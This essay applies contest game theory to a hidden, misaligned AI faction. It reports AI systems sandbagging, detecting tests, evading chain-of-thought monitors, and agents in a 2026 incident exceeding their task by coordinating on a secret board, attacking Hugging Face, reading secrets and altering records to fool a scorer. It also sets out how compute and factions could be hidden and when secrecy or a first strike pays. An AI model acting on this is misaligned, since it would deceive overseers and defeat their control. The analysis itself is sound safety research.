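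Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, varied the payment for staying out and whether entrants learned the number of rivals. As predicted, fewer people entered when the payment was higher. Disclosure was predicted to have no effect on total effort. This held when the payment was low, but disclosure raised total effort when the payment was high. Learning the number of rivals matters more when the payment is high because few people enter. Entrants who learn they are alone can win with very little effort, while those who learn they have a rival have a reason to try harder.

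The effect of disclosure may also depend on how the cost of effort changes. Liu found that in lottery-type contests with voluntary entry, telling players the number of entrants can raise total effort if each extra unit of effort costs less than the last, while concealing the number can raise total effort if each extra unit costs more.

None of these experiments tests the earlier example, in which two players doubt that a third exists. Participants are all uncertain about one another in the same way, so the results apply to uncertainty about the number of rivals but not to the advantage of a player whose existence is in doubt.

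### Why do people spend too much?

Sheremeta lists several explanations, including mistakes, pleasure in winning, concern about how well the rival does, and a distorted sense of probabilities. Data from Brookins and colleagues allow a rough check on the first three.

If winning brings pleasure worth w points on top of a prize of 500, equal players should each spend (500 + w)/4, whether they move first or second. In the first 15 rounds, players with equal values spent 403 points on average, so w would have to be about 1,100, more than twice the prize. In the last 15 they spent 229, so w would have to be about 420. A fall that large is easier to explain if people learned that they were wasting points, since they saw both players' spending, their own chance of winning and their payoff after every round, although the thrill of winning may also wear off. Mistakes therefore probably account for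 much of the early overspending. The overspending that remains after 30 rounds could come from pleasure, further mistakes or both.

Envy is hard to tell apart from the pleasure of winning in this setting, because a player who feels each point the rival gains as a loss of s points behaves as if the prize were worth (1 + s) times as much. The later spending fits an s of about 0.8.

Experimenters have tried to isolate pleasure in winning by running contests for a prize worth nothing. Some people spend money even then, and these people also tend to overspend when the prize is real. But they may be making mistakes in both contests rather than spending for the pleasure of winning.

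Pleasure in winning helps underdogs because it adds the same amount to both players' prizes, which narrows the relative gap between them. If the prize is worth 1 to one player and 4 to the other, an extra 1 for winning raises the weaker player's chance in a lottery contest from 20% to 29%.

Attitudes to risk do not explain overspending well. Most people dislike risk, and Brookins and colleagues found that second movers spent about 12 points less for each one-step increase in risk aversion on a scale from 0 to 21, although the estimate is only marginally significant.

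Dislike of losses may explain the people who drop out. Müller and Schotter attribute both the dropouts and the overwork to loss aversion, which means that losing a sum hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. We can check this in the earlier all-pay example with strengths between 0 and 1, in which a player of strength v makes an effort of v²/2. If losses count double, the equilibrium effort becomes

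v² / (2·(2 − v)).

With loss aversion, a player with a strength of 0.3 cuts its effort by 41%, and one with a strength of 0.9 by 9%. Weak players cut more because they lose more often. No player increases its effort, so in this simple version loss aversion produces the dropouts but not the workaholics. Explaining overwork requires another factor, such as pleasure in winning or a greater willingness to gamble to avoid a loss than to make a gain. That willingness can produce both very low and very high efforts.

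### From students to armies

Students in the experiment by Brookins and colleagues had little to lose from mistakes. A prize of 500 points was worth $2.50, and each round had a one-in-ten chance of counting, so wasting 100 points cost a student five cents on average. A government about to spend billions has more reason to work out its best reply, and staff to do it. But the students had 30 tries and received a fresh 1,000 points each time, while a state that loses a war may not get a second attempt. The early rounds, in which students spent about three times the equilibrium amount, may therefore be the better guide to how people behave in a contest they have never fought before.

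The experimenters also told students that a rival's value was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 900, whereas a general staff is not told the odds that an enemy has a secret reserve. The experiments therefore show how people respond to known odds, but reveal little about what they do when they have to guess the odds or have not thought of the danger. Nor did anyone in these lottery contests spend weeks hiding an advantage. The nearest evidence comes from repeated procurement auctions, in which bidders imitate other types more often when they know that all their bids will be published. This supports the idea that people hold back to keep rivals from learning their strength.

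An AI system may not share human subjects' pleasure in winning, envy and loss aversion, so a contest between people and an AI system could pair a side that overspends with one that calculates. Suppose the visible side spends 72% more than its equilibrium amount, and the hidden side expects this and responds optimally. In the quarter-or-equal example, the visible side spends 0.316 instead of 0.184. The weak type gives up, the equal type's gain falls from 0.327 to 0.192, and the visible side's average gain is 0.465, slightly more than the 0.459 it would get in equilibrium. Overspending helps the visible side here in the same way that committing to high spending helps a favourite. In the equal-or-nine example, where the visible side is probably the underdog, the same overspending cuts its average gain from 0.102 to 0.059.

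## How much could a misaligned AI faction hide?

The last example assumed that an AI system was the hidden side and people were the visible side. Suppose a group of AI systems worked together toward goals their developers did not intend. This misaligned faction could hide its allegiance (which systems belong to it), its capability (what those systems can do) and its holdings (the computing power, money, copies and access they control). Developers can test for capability and search for holdings, but they have to infer allegiance from behaviour.

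Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to conceal something, so it shows how well concealment could work but not how often models would try it. The main exception is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for.

### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two forms: a model can hide a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions on its release, or hold back effort on work that safety depends on, such as security reviews or research on controlling AI systems. Hiding an ability makes a faction stronger than it looks, while holding back on safety work makes the developer weaker than it looks, because the developer counts the AI systems that review its code among its own resources.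 Those systems would then have better information about the developer's strength than the developer has.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could catch a model that hides an ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the project. One team prepared five models. Two scored lower on certain tests than they could have, and three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

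With 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and suspected all three honest ones. In a second phase, when they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, they got two right, compared with the 2.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

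Bringing out the hidden abilities was much easier than proving that a model was hiding them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove sandbagging. This is not a problem for a developer that only wants to know how strong a model is, since it learns the model's ability either way.

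Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to find out what a model can do. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back during this process on tasks in biosecurity and AI research. The models kept their low scores through training that should have raised them, and still did well on unrelated tasks. However, monitors could detect them by reading their reasoning or by seeing only their actions, and training on examples of good answers quickly brought the abilities back. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back if they have enough information about their training, but these models mostly lack the tendency to act on such reasoning.

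In both studies, researchers built the underperformance into the models, and a model that held back for its own reasons might be easier or harder to catch. The remedy that worked in both also needs examples of good answers. Evaluators can supply these for a biology exam, but not for an ability that no person has, and on open-ended safety research they may not be able to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

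### Recognising a test

A developer would probably replace a model that underperformed everywhere, because it would be of little use. A faction would therefore benefit from having its members underperform only in tests, which requires them to detect when they are being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The dataset has 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

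Choosing the questions separately for each model raised some scores by up to 0.08, so studies that ask every model the same questions can understate the ability to recognize tests. The scores also don't measure whether a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or acts on its conclusion.

A faction that sometimes failed to recognise tests would risk revealing its abilities. On a test with checkable answers, one success shows that a model has an ability even if it fails every other test, so a model hiding that ability has to hold back every time. Suppose it has an 80% chance of recognising each test, its mistakes are independent, and its developer runs 20 tests. It would hide its ability on all 20 only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance of recognising each test, it would do so about 36% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because tests of the same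 kind resemble one another. A model could also hold back whenever it is in doubt, but it would then do worse on real work.

Test awareness also weakens evidence that a model behaves well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra, the company's newest flagship model, worked on 54,218 coding tasks taken from employees' past requests. In 9.6% of them, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

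### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI models to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. This monitoring matters most for detecting sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose. OpenAI points out that a monitor that sees only actions has trouble distinguishing sandbagging from a lack of ability.

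OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misconduct is harder for monitors to detect in what it writes. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it did so without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch this.

OpenAI also measures how well models follow arbitrary rules about their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning this way might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words) long, GPT-5.5 followed the rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

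Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor when nobody told it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of this to shorter reasoning texts, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap between the two models mostly closes when both write at length.

Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

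Other results suggest limits on what Astra could hide. Astra almost never got sabotage past a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning and that OpenAI had tuned to catch as much as possible. Astra also seems unable to disguise the reasoning it needs for a hard task as unrelated text. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that monitor relies on the models' reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor partly does, some of the difference could come from the monitor catching less of Astra's misconduct.

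### The Hugging Face incident

Tests of allegiance put a model in a situation where it could work against its developer and record what it does. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to. In Apollo's simulated study of AI welfare, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so at best these results set a lower limit on misconduct.

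The July incident happened outside such a set-up. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of AI models that work through tasks by themselves) on a difficult cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of these then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours, more than 90% joined quickly, although they recognised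 that the attack was outside their task. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

The table shows how long this coordination lasted before OpenAI understood it. Most dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

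| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | 0 |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and the internet | about 14 |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the board but let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; its repairs also wipe the board | 54 |
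| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 62 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 69 |

People at OpenAI saw the board within about two weeks, but it took them 69 days to understand what it meant. The company missed the coordination partly because different people had different parts of the evidence. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May.

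These dates could underestimate or overestimate how long a faction could stay hidden. The agents wrote openly to each other, and in the cases METR saw, those that wanted to alter records of their own actions were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. A group that wanted to hide from people would have taken more care. On the other hand, OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to released products. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe, and the company now monitors all of Astra's work with tools.

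The incident also raises a problem for contest models in which each player has a fixed type before the contest starts. Most of the agents were copies of the same internal research model, yet only a small minority of those launched took part. The ones that did were mostly stuck on their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. A copy with an easier task, or one that never found the board, might have shown no sign of disloyalty. A developer that tests one copy in isolation could therefore learn little about what a thousand copies would do together.

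These agents wanted to pass a test and were not a faction with lasting goals. They got in each other's way, and much of the activity ended when their runs did. But uncertainty about allegiance spread to the investigation itself. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice it lying but could not rule out that it had.

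### Computing power, copies and access

Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power.

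Small sites would be harder to detect, because a small data centre's power use looks much like that of a hospital, a hotel or a cold store. A site that generates its own power would not show up in a grid operator's records. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 10 MW can run about 7,700 chips, and one that draws 0.1 MW about 77. Running the 100,000 chips would take 13 of the larger sites or 1,300 of the smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.

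A faction could use scattered sites more effectively to run copies of an existing model than to train a new one, since training at scale works best when the chips have fast connections to each other. If one copy needs eight chips, a 0.1 MW site could run nine copies. Chips' performance per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so after two years a site of about 51 MW could do the work of the 130 MW site.

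Inspections, suppliers' records and infrared images can help find secret sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that well-hidden sites will be hard to find with these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. An ordinary industrial building would be an easier hiding place, since equipment deliveries and staff visits would look normal there.

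These studies are about what a state could hide from other states. A state has land, builders and a budget, while an AI faction without human helpers would have to work through computers that belong to someone else. If it took over 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would have as much computing power as 13 of the 0.1 MW sites without building anything, and the owner might mistake the loss for ordinary variation.

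AISI tested some of the skills this would require in RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and setting up copies and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 families, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each family's tasks counted. It could rent cloud servers, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. That model dates from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

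The July agents mostly acquired access. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Another internal model then gained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind, so access can outlast the agents that first obtained it.

The owners of stolen resources have a reason to look for the thief. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they broke in, a week before OpenAI connected the agents to the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned they had been cut off only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that they were already useless. A faction that relied on stealing from many owners would need all of them to be careless, or would have to take so little from each that nobody looked.

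### How public is the aligned side?

AI companies publish a lot about their models, including the models' weaknesses. Astra's system card explains which kinds of monitoring work poorly on the model. Outside researchers can use this information to judge the risk, and so could an AI system that found it in its training data or online.

Much else stays private. The model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only, and the public learned of its role after the attack. Three days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that OpenAI gave no date for releasing them. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after the admission. METR's investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board and the break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI also redacted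 information about how it had trained and used the model.

Companies and states also hide things from each other. The data centre counts above are probably too low because they miss private corporate sites and some in China. This secrecy may help a faction hide, since an unexplained building full of chips is less suspicious when governments and companies run secret ones too.

The contest depends on how much of the aligned side the faction can see, and a developer's defences may be visible to its own models even when they are hidden from the public. AI systems that work inside a developer's network may have access to code, plans and security tools that no outsider has. The secrets the July agents read included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring.

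Yet the July agents badly misjudged OpenAI in one respect. Most had found a way to get the answers they needed early on, but they had read ExploitGym's published paper, which describes a second check on how an agent found its answer. They spent days trying to get around that check, and as part of the effort they attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the extra effort caused by their misjudgment did not improve their scores.

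## How would a contest go between a hidden AI faction and a visible aligned side?

In July 2026, OpenAI knew how many agents it had launched but not how many had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A misaligned faction could put a developer in the same position on a larger scale. The developer could count all its chips and models and still not know which of them worked for the faction. The formulas from the earlier sections give odds for contests with this kind of hidden allegiance. The figures below are new calculations from those formulas, not published results, and they illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast what any real AI system would do.

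### A public total and a secret split

Suppose everyone knows the total stock of computing power, money and AI systems, but a share s of it secretly serves a misaligned faction. The rest serves the aligned side, meaning people and the AI systems that actually work for them. Each side decides what fraction of its time to put into the contest, a for the aligned side and b for the faction. Its effective effort is its resources multiplied by that fraction. Time spent on the contest can't be used for anything else, and a side that spent all its time on the contest would lose as much value elsewhere as winning is worth.

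In a lottery contest, the aligned side's chance of winning is then

(1 − s)·a / ((1 − s)·a + s·b).

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − s gives

a / (a + e·b), with e = s/(1 − s).

The aligned side does not know s, so it does not know its own strength either. But its cost is a regardless of s, and s affects its chance of winning only through the ratio e. It therefore has the same problem as the insurer facing a claimant with unknown injuries, and the same formulas apply. The uninformed mining company faced a different problem because the site's unknown value changed what it stood to win.

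Two assumptions matter here. The first is that a side's cost of effort falls in proportion as its resources grow. This favours the aligned side, because if an hour on a chip cost both sides the same, the faction would compete on equal terms until it ran out of chips. The second is that the aligned side cannot see, before choosing its effort, how much work its systems deliver. If it could, it would notice the missing share and learn s.

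When both sides know s, the faction wins with chance s, and each side spends s(1 − s) of the value of the prize.

### A tenth or three tenths

Suppose the faction is equally likely to hold 10% or 30% of all resources, so that e is 1/9 or 3/7. If both types fought, the aligned side would spend 0.115. That is more than the smaller type's e of 1/9, so the smaller type gives up. When only the larger type fights, the aligned side spends 21/169, or about 0.124, and the larger type wins with probability 6/13.

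If the aligned side gives the 30% share a probability of only 10%, both factions fight, and the aligned side spends 0.093.

| | Share known | Share hidden, even odds | Share hidden, 30% thought 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned side's spending against a 10% faction | 0.09 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Aligned side's spending against a 30% faction | 0.21 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| 10% faction's chance of winning | 10% | 0% | 8.3% |
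| 30% faction's chance of winning | 30% | 46.2% | 53.3% |
| 30% faction's expected gain | 0.09 | 0.213 | 0.284 |

Averaged over both possible shares, secrecy slightly lowers the aligned side's chance of winning, from 80% to 76.9% if the two shares are equally likely and from 88% to 87.2% if the 30% share is thought unlikely. The aligned side's average gain, minus its spending, falls from 0.650 to 0.645 in the first case and rises from 0.778 to 0.779 in the second.

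The loss falls almost entirely on the occasions when the faction is larger than expected. With even odds, the aligned side does ten points better against the small faction and 16 points worse against the large one. When it thinks the large faction is unlikely, it does 23 points worse against it. A company that fights many lawsuits can absorb a few bad surprises because they average out. But a contest over control of advanced AI might happen only once, and a nearly unchanged average helps little if the aligned side faces the 30% faction.

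### A faction that may not exist

People do not yet know of any lasting AI faction, so the more realistic doubt is whether one exists at all. Let p be the probability that the aligned side gives to a faction with ratio e, and suppose that otherwise there is no faction. A faction that does not exist makes no effort, so the formula for a weak type that gives up applies, and the faction, if it exists, wins with chance

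e / (e + p).

Doubt about whether a hidden faction exists has the same effect as weakening the aligned side. If the aligned side thinks the faction has a 50% chance of existing, the faction does as well as it would against an aligned side that was half as strong but knew the faction existed.

| Faction's share of resources | Certain to exist | Thought 50% likely | Thought 10% likely | Thought 1% likely |
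|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

If the faction exists, it is more likely than not to win once e is larger than p. When the faction has a 10% share and a 10% probability of existing, the aligned side spends 0.025, compared with 0.09 against a faction it knew about. The aligned side's overall risk of losing is 5.3%, compared with 1% if it always knew whether a faction existed.

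The right-hand column exaggerates the faction's chances because it uses the lottery rule, which is least plausible when both sides make little effort. Under that rule, a small effort usually beats an even smaller one. But a small faction facing an unprepared world might still lack the means to take control, however little anyone did to stop it.

### When the aligned side commits everything

The answer is very different in the General Lotto game, where both sides have fixed forces with no other use. There, a hidden force that is certain to be smaller than the visible one gains nothing from secrecy. The same is true of hidden allegiance if the faction's members are spread evenly, so that every front loses the same fraction of its aligned force. The faction's budget is again e, as a fraction of the aligned side's budget. If the faction has less than half of all resources, e is below 1, and the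 aligned side's best plan is the same whatever the faction's exact size. A faction with 30% of all resources takes 21.4% of the fronts and one with 10% takes 5.6%, whether or not anyone knows its size.

The two models differ in their rules for winning and in whether effort has another use. Changing one difference at a time shows which matters. The table gives the results for a 30% faction, first when people know its share and then when they think 10% and 30% are equally likely.

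| | Lottery rule | Larger force takes each front |
|---|---|---|
| Effort has other uses | 30%, then 46.2% | 21.4%, then 42.9% |
| Each side commits all it has | 30%, then 30% | 21.4%, then 21.4% |

Secrecy helps the faction under both rules in the top row but under neither in the bottom row. If both sides commit all their resources to a lottery contest, the faction's chance of winning equals its share of the total, whatever either side believes.

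The top right figure comes from Paarporn and colleagues' formulas for forces that cost money. Against a faction that holds 30%, the aligned side sends an average force of 0.214 to each front, whether the share is known or hidden. But the faction fights on six fronts in seven when its share is hidden, and on only three in seven when it is known. The aligned side would normally answer such an active rival with larger forces, but here its rival is the 10% faction half the time, and that faction sends nothing. The 30% faction spends as much on forces as it wins, so its net gain is zero in both cases, while the aligned side's average gain falls from 0.73 to 0.57 when the share is hidden.

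In the real world, how much a faction gains from hiding its size therefore depends on how much the aligned side holds back. At present, AI companies use most of their chips to serve customers and build new models, so the top row is closer to reality. In an open conflict, governments and companies would probably put most of their resources into the fight, and secrecy about the faction's size would no longer help it. Surprise would help a faction most if it could win before its rival made that change.

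The Lotto result also fails if the faction might hold a majority. In the earlier example, the hidden budget was either 0.25 or 2, which corresponds to a faction with a fifth or two thirds of all resources, and the stronger type gained 13 points from secrecy. The range could be this wide because many AI systems are copies of one model and might change sides together. The July attack is evidence against them changing sides together, since only a minority of the copies took part.

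The result also doesn't hold if the faction's members are concentrated on a few important fronts. If most of the systems that monitor a company's security belonged to the faction, the aligned side would have almost nothing there, however large it was overall.

### Who hides and who comes forward

In the lottery contest, the product of the two possible strength ratios determines who gains from secrecy. When allegiance is hidden, a faction with share s of the total has a strength ratio of s/(1 − s), so the product is below 1 exactly when the two possible shares add up to less than 100%. In that case, a faction of the larger possible size gains by hiding its size, and one of the smaller size loses. Any two minority shares add up to less than 100%, so a large minority faction always wants the other side to think it may be smaller.

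A dominant faction might prefer to show itself. Suppose a faction holds either 30% or 80%, with even odds, so the two possible shares add up to 110%. The 80% faction gains 0.64 if its size is known and 0.61 if it is hidden, because an aligned side that knows it is badly outmatched fights less. The 30% faction now gains from secrecy for the opposite reason to before, because the aligned side fears that it may be hopelessly outmatched and holds back.

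A 10% faction that people might take for a 30% one would like to prove how small it is, because it would then gain 0.01 instead of nothing. In the claimant's case, a similar incentive started the unravelling that revealed everyone's strength, but that is unlikely here. To prove its size, a faction would have to identify itself, and people could then switch its members off. It also could not prove that it had no other members. Silence is therefore consistent with a small faction, a large one or none.

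An AI system's silence about its capability may not show whether it is loyal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyses a game in which capable AI systems hide their capability whether or not they are aligned, so evaluation does not show which ones are misaligned. Asking the systems whether they are loyal doesn't help either, because they would all say yes, and Epstein and Mealem found that claims a player can fake reveal nothing.

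### What inspection is worth

An inspection could reveal how large the faction is, establish an upper limit on its size, or identify its members. Learning the size helps the aligned side little if the faction knows about the inspection. If the faction's share is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, learning which it is raises the aligned side's average gain from 0.645 to 0.650. If the 30% share has only a 10% chance, learning the size lowers the gain by about 0.0005, because the aligned side no longer discourages the small faction by putting in extra effort.

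A secret inspection helps the aligned side more, since the faction still chooses its effort as if its size were hidden. The aligned side's average gain rises to 0.727 in the first case and 0.787 in the second. In the first case, the aligned side needs little effort against the small faction, which has already given up, and its chance of beating the large one rises from 54% to 67%.

Information can also hurt the side it was meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI observes a defender's type and can disclose it publicly before an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The defender can do worse than it would without the AI. The AI could avoid the harm by committing beforehand to say nothing useful, but that commitment isn't credible because the AI has a reason to disclose the type once it knows it.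 An inspector whose findings always leak could have the same effect.

This trap does not arise in the General Lotto game with fixed budgets, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. But there too, the aligned side gains nothing by learning the exact size of a minority faction.

An upper limit on the faction's share helps the aligned side in both models. In the Lotto game, the aligned side needs to show only that the faction holds less than half. In the lottery contest, a tighter limit lets it spend less. If the faction's share is at most m, the aligned side can publicly commit to spend m(1 − m). A faction at the limit then wins with probability m, and a smaller one wins less often.

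| Largest possible share | Spending needed | Faction's best possible chance | Aligned side's gain at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |

Counting chips does not set such a limit, because it bounds the total but does not show which side uses them. A developer could set one by restricting what any group of systems can control together, whatever their loyalties. For example, if no more than a tenth of its systems could exchange messages with one another, a faction larger than that would struggle to coordinate.

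Identifying the faction's members helps the aligned side most. If an inspection finds half of a 30% faction and the developer returns those resources to loyal use, the faction's share falls to 15%. If both sides know this, the aligned side's gain rises from 0.49 to 0.72. Even finding only one member in ten raises it to 0.53, an increase eight times as large as the one from publicly learning the faction's size in the even-odds case.

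The aligned side can use secrecy too. A developer that cannot watch every system closely could choose at random which ones to examine, like the commander who assigns costly troops at random. This works only if the faction cannot read the schedule, so the developer would have to keep it off the networks where its AI systems work.

### Can a majority copy any plan?

A more optimistic argument holds that a minority cannot gain much, whatever it does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If humans split into 99 groups of equal size, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, humans should end up with 99% of the influence. The argument assumes that for any plan the AI has, a human group with the same resources has a plan that captures about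 as much flexible influence, meaning influence that people can decide how to use later. Christiano treats this assumption as a plausible default and lists 11 ways it could fail, starting with people being able to build capable AI but not aligned AI.

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor studies games in which the players' shares always add up to 1 and no player has a special position. She proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k, can secure at least that fraction of the total on average. The coalition divides itself into groups as large as the rival coalition, and each group chooses its actions the way the rival does. By symmetry, no group does worse than the rival. A 90% majority can therefore secure 90%, but a 70% majority contains only two full groups of 30%, so the theorem guarantees it two thirds.

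In the lottery contest where the hidden faction is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the aligned side wins only 53.8% of the time against the 30% faction. The theorem does not apply because each side's effort is subtracted from its gain, so the two gains no longer add up to a fixed total. The 30% faction's effort is 0.249, twice the aligned side's. The aligned side could win 70% of the time by copying that effort, but it doesn't because it can't tell which faction it faces. It would have to make the same effort against the 10% faction too, and its average gain would fall from 0.645 to 0.60.

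Lukas Finnveden makes a broader version of this point in the discussion below Christiano's post. Taylor's argument requires games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the real world is not like that. Finnveden also mentions threats to destroy value, and notes that humans want many things besides long-term influence, such as staying alive. The cost of effort is a similar consideration, because people hold back when they have other uses for their time and money, while a faction that wants only influence has no other uses for its own.

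Secrecy also raises the question of whether a majority can copy a plan it cannot see. Taylor acknowledges that the majority has to know something about its rivals' strategies, and that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. Wei Dai, another commenter, raises the danger of "cryptic strategies", which the aligned AI cannot observe or understand. Christiano replies that the aligned AI does not need to watch its rival, because it can find good plans by the same procedure its rival used. The strategy-stealing argument in game theory similarly relies only on a strategy the other player could have used.

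Dai doubts that an AI which follows its users' short-term wishes can run that procedure. Christiano answers that if users expect the resources other AIs are gathering to be more useful, their own AI would do better to gather the same ones. Dai replies that knowing this may not help. In his example, a chess player facing a superhuman program can see that it is getting better positions but can do nothing about it without handing every move to a program of his own.

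Christiano's point about using the same procedure addresses the problem of hidden plans well. An aligned AI as capable as the faction could work out that a faction would hide, build up its resources and strike without warning. The point is weaker on hidden allegiance, because planning can't reveal which systems belong to the faction. If the faction's best plan is to strike first, the majority's equivalent is also to strike first, but the majority doesn't know which systems to strike. To be certain of hitting a 1% faction, it would have to switch off every system.

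The aligned majority cannot easily hide its own strength, because when the total is public, a faction that knows its own share can subtract it to find the majority's.

Uncertainty about allegiance can weaken the aligned side before a contest begins. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to defend against bad ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good ones. Suppose people cannot tell which systems are loyal, so they keep half of the loyal resources out of the contest. A faction with 30% of all resources then faces only 35%, and wins 46% of the time even if everyone knows its size. It has the same chance when the aligned side uses all its resources but thinks the faction is as likely to be the small one as the 30% one.

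### Unequal stakes, later rounds and wrong guesses

The earlier figures are for the case where winning is worth the same to both sides, relative to the value of their time. Doubling the faction's stakes doubles e. A 30% faction then wins 46% of the time if the aligned side knows its size, and 55% if the aligned side thinks it might be the 10% faction. Doubling the aligned side's stakes instead gives 18% and 30%. Secrecy still helps the larger faction, but the stakes matter about as much as what each side knows. Hidden abilities have the same effect as higher stakes, since a faction whose members can do twice as much work also has twice the e.

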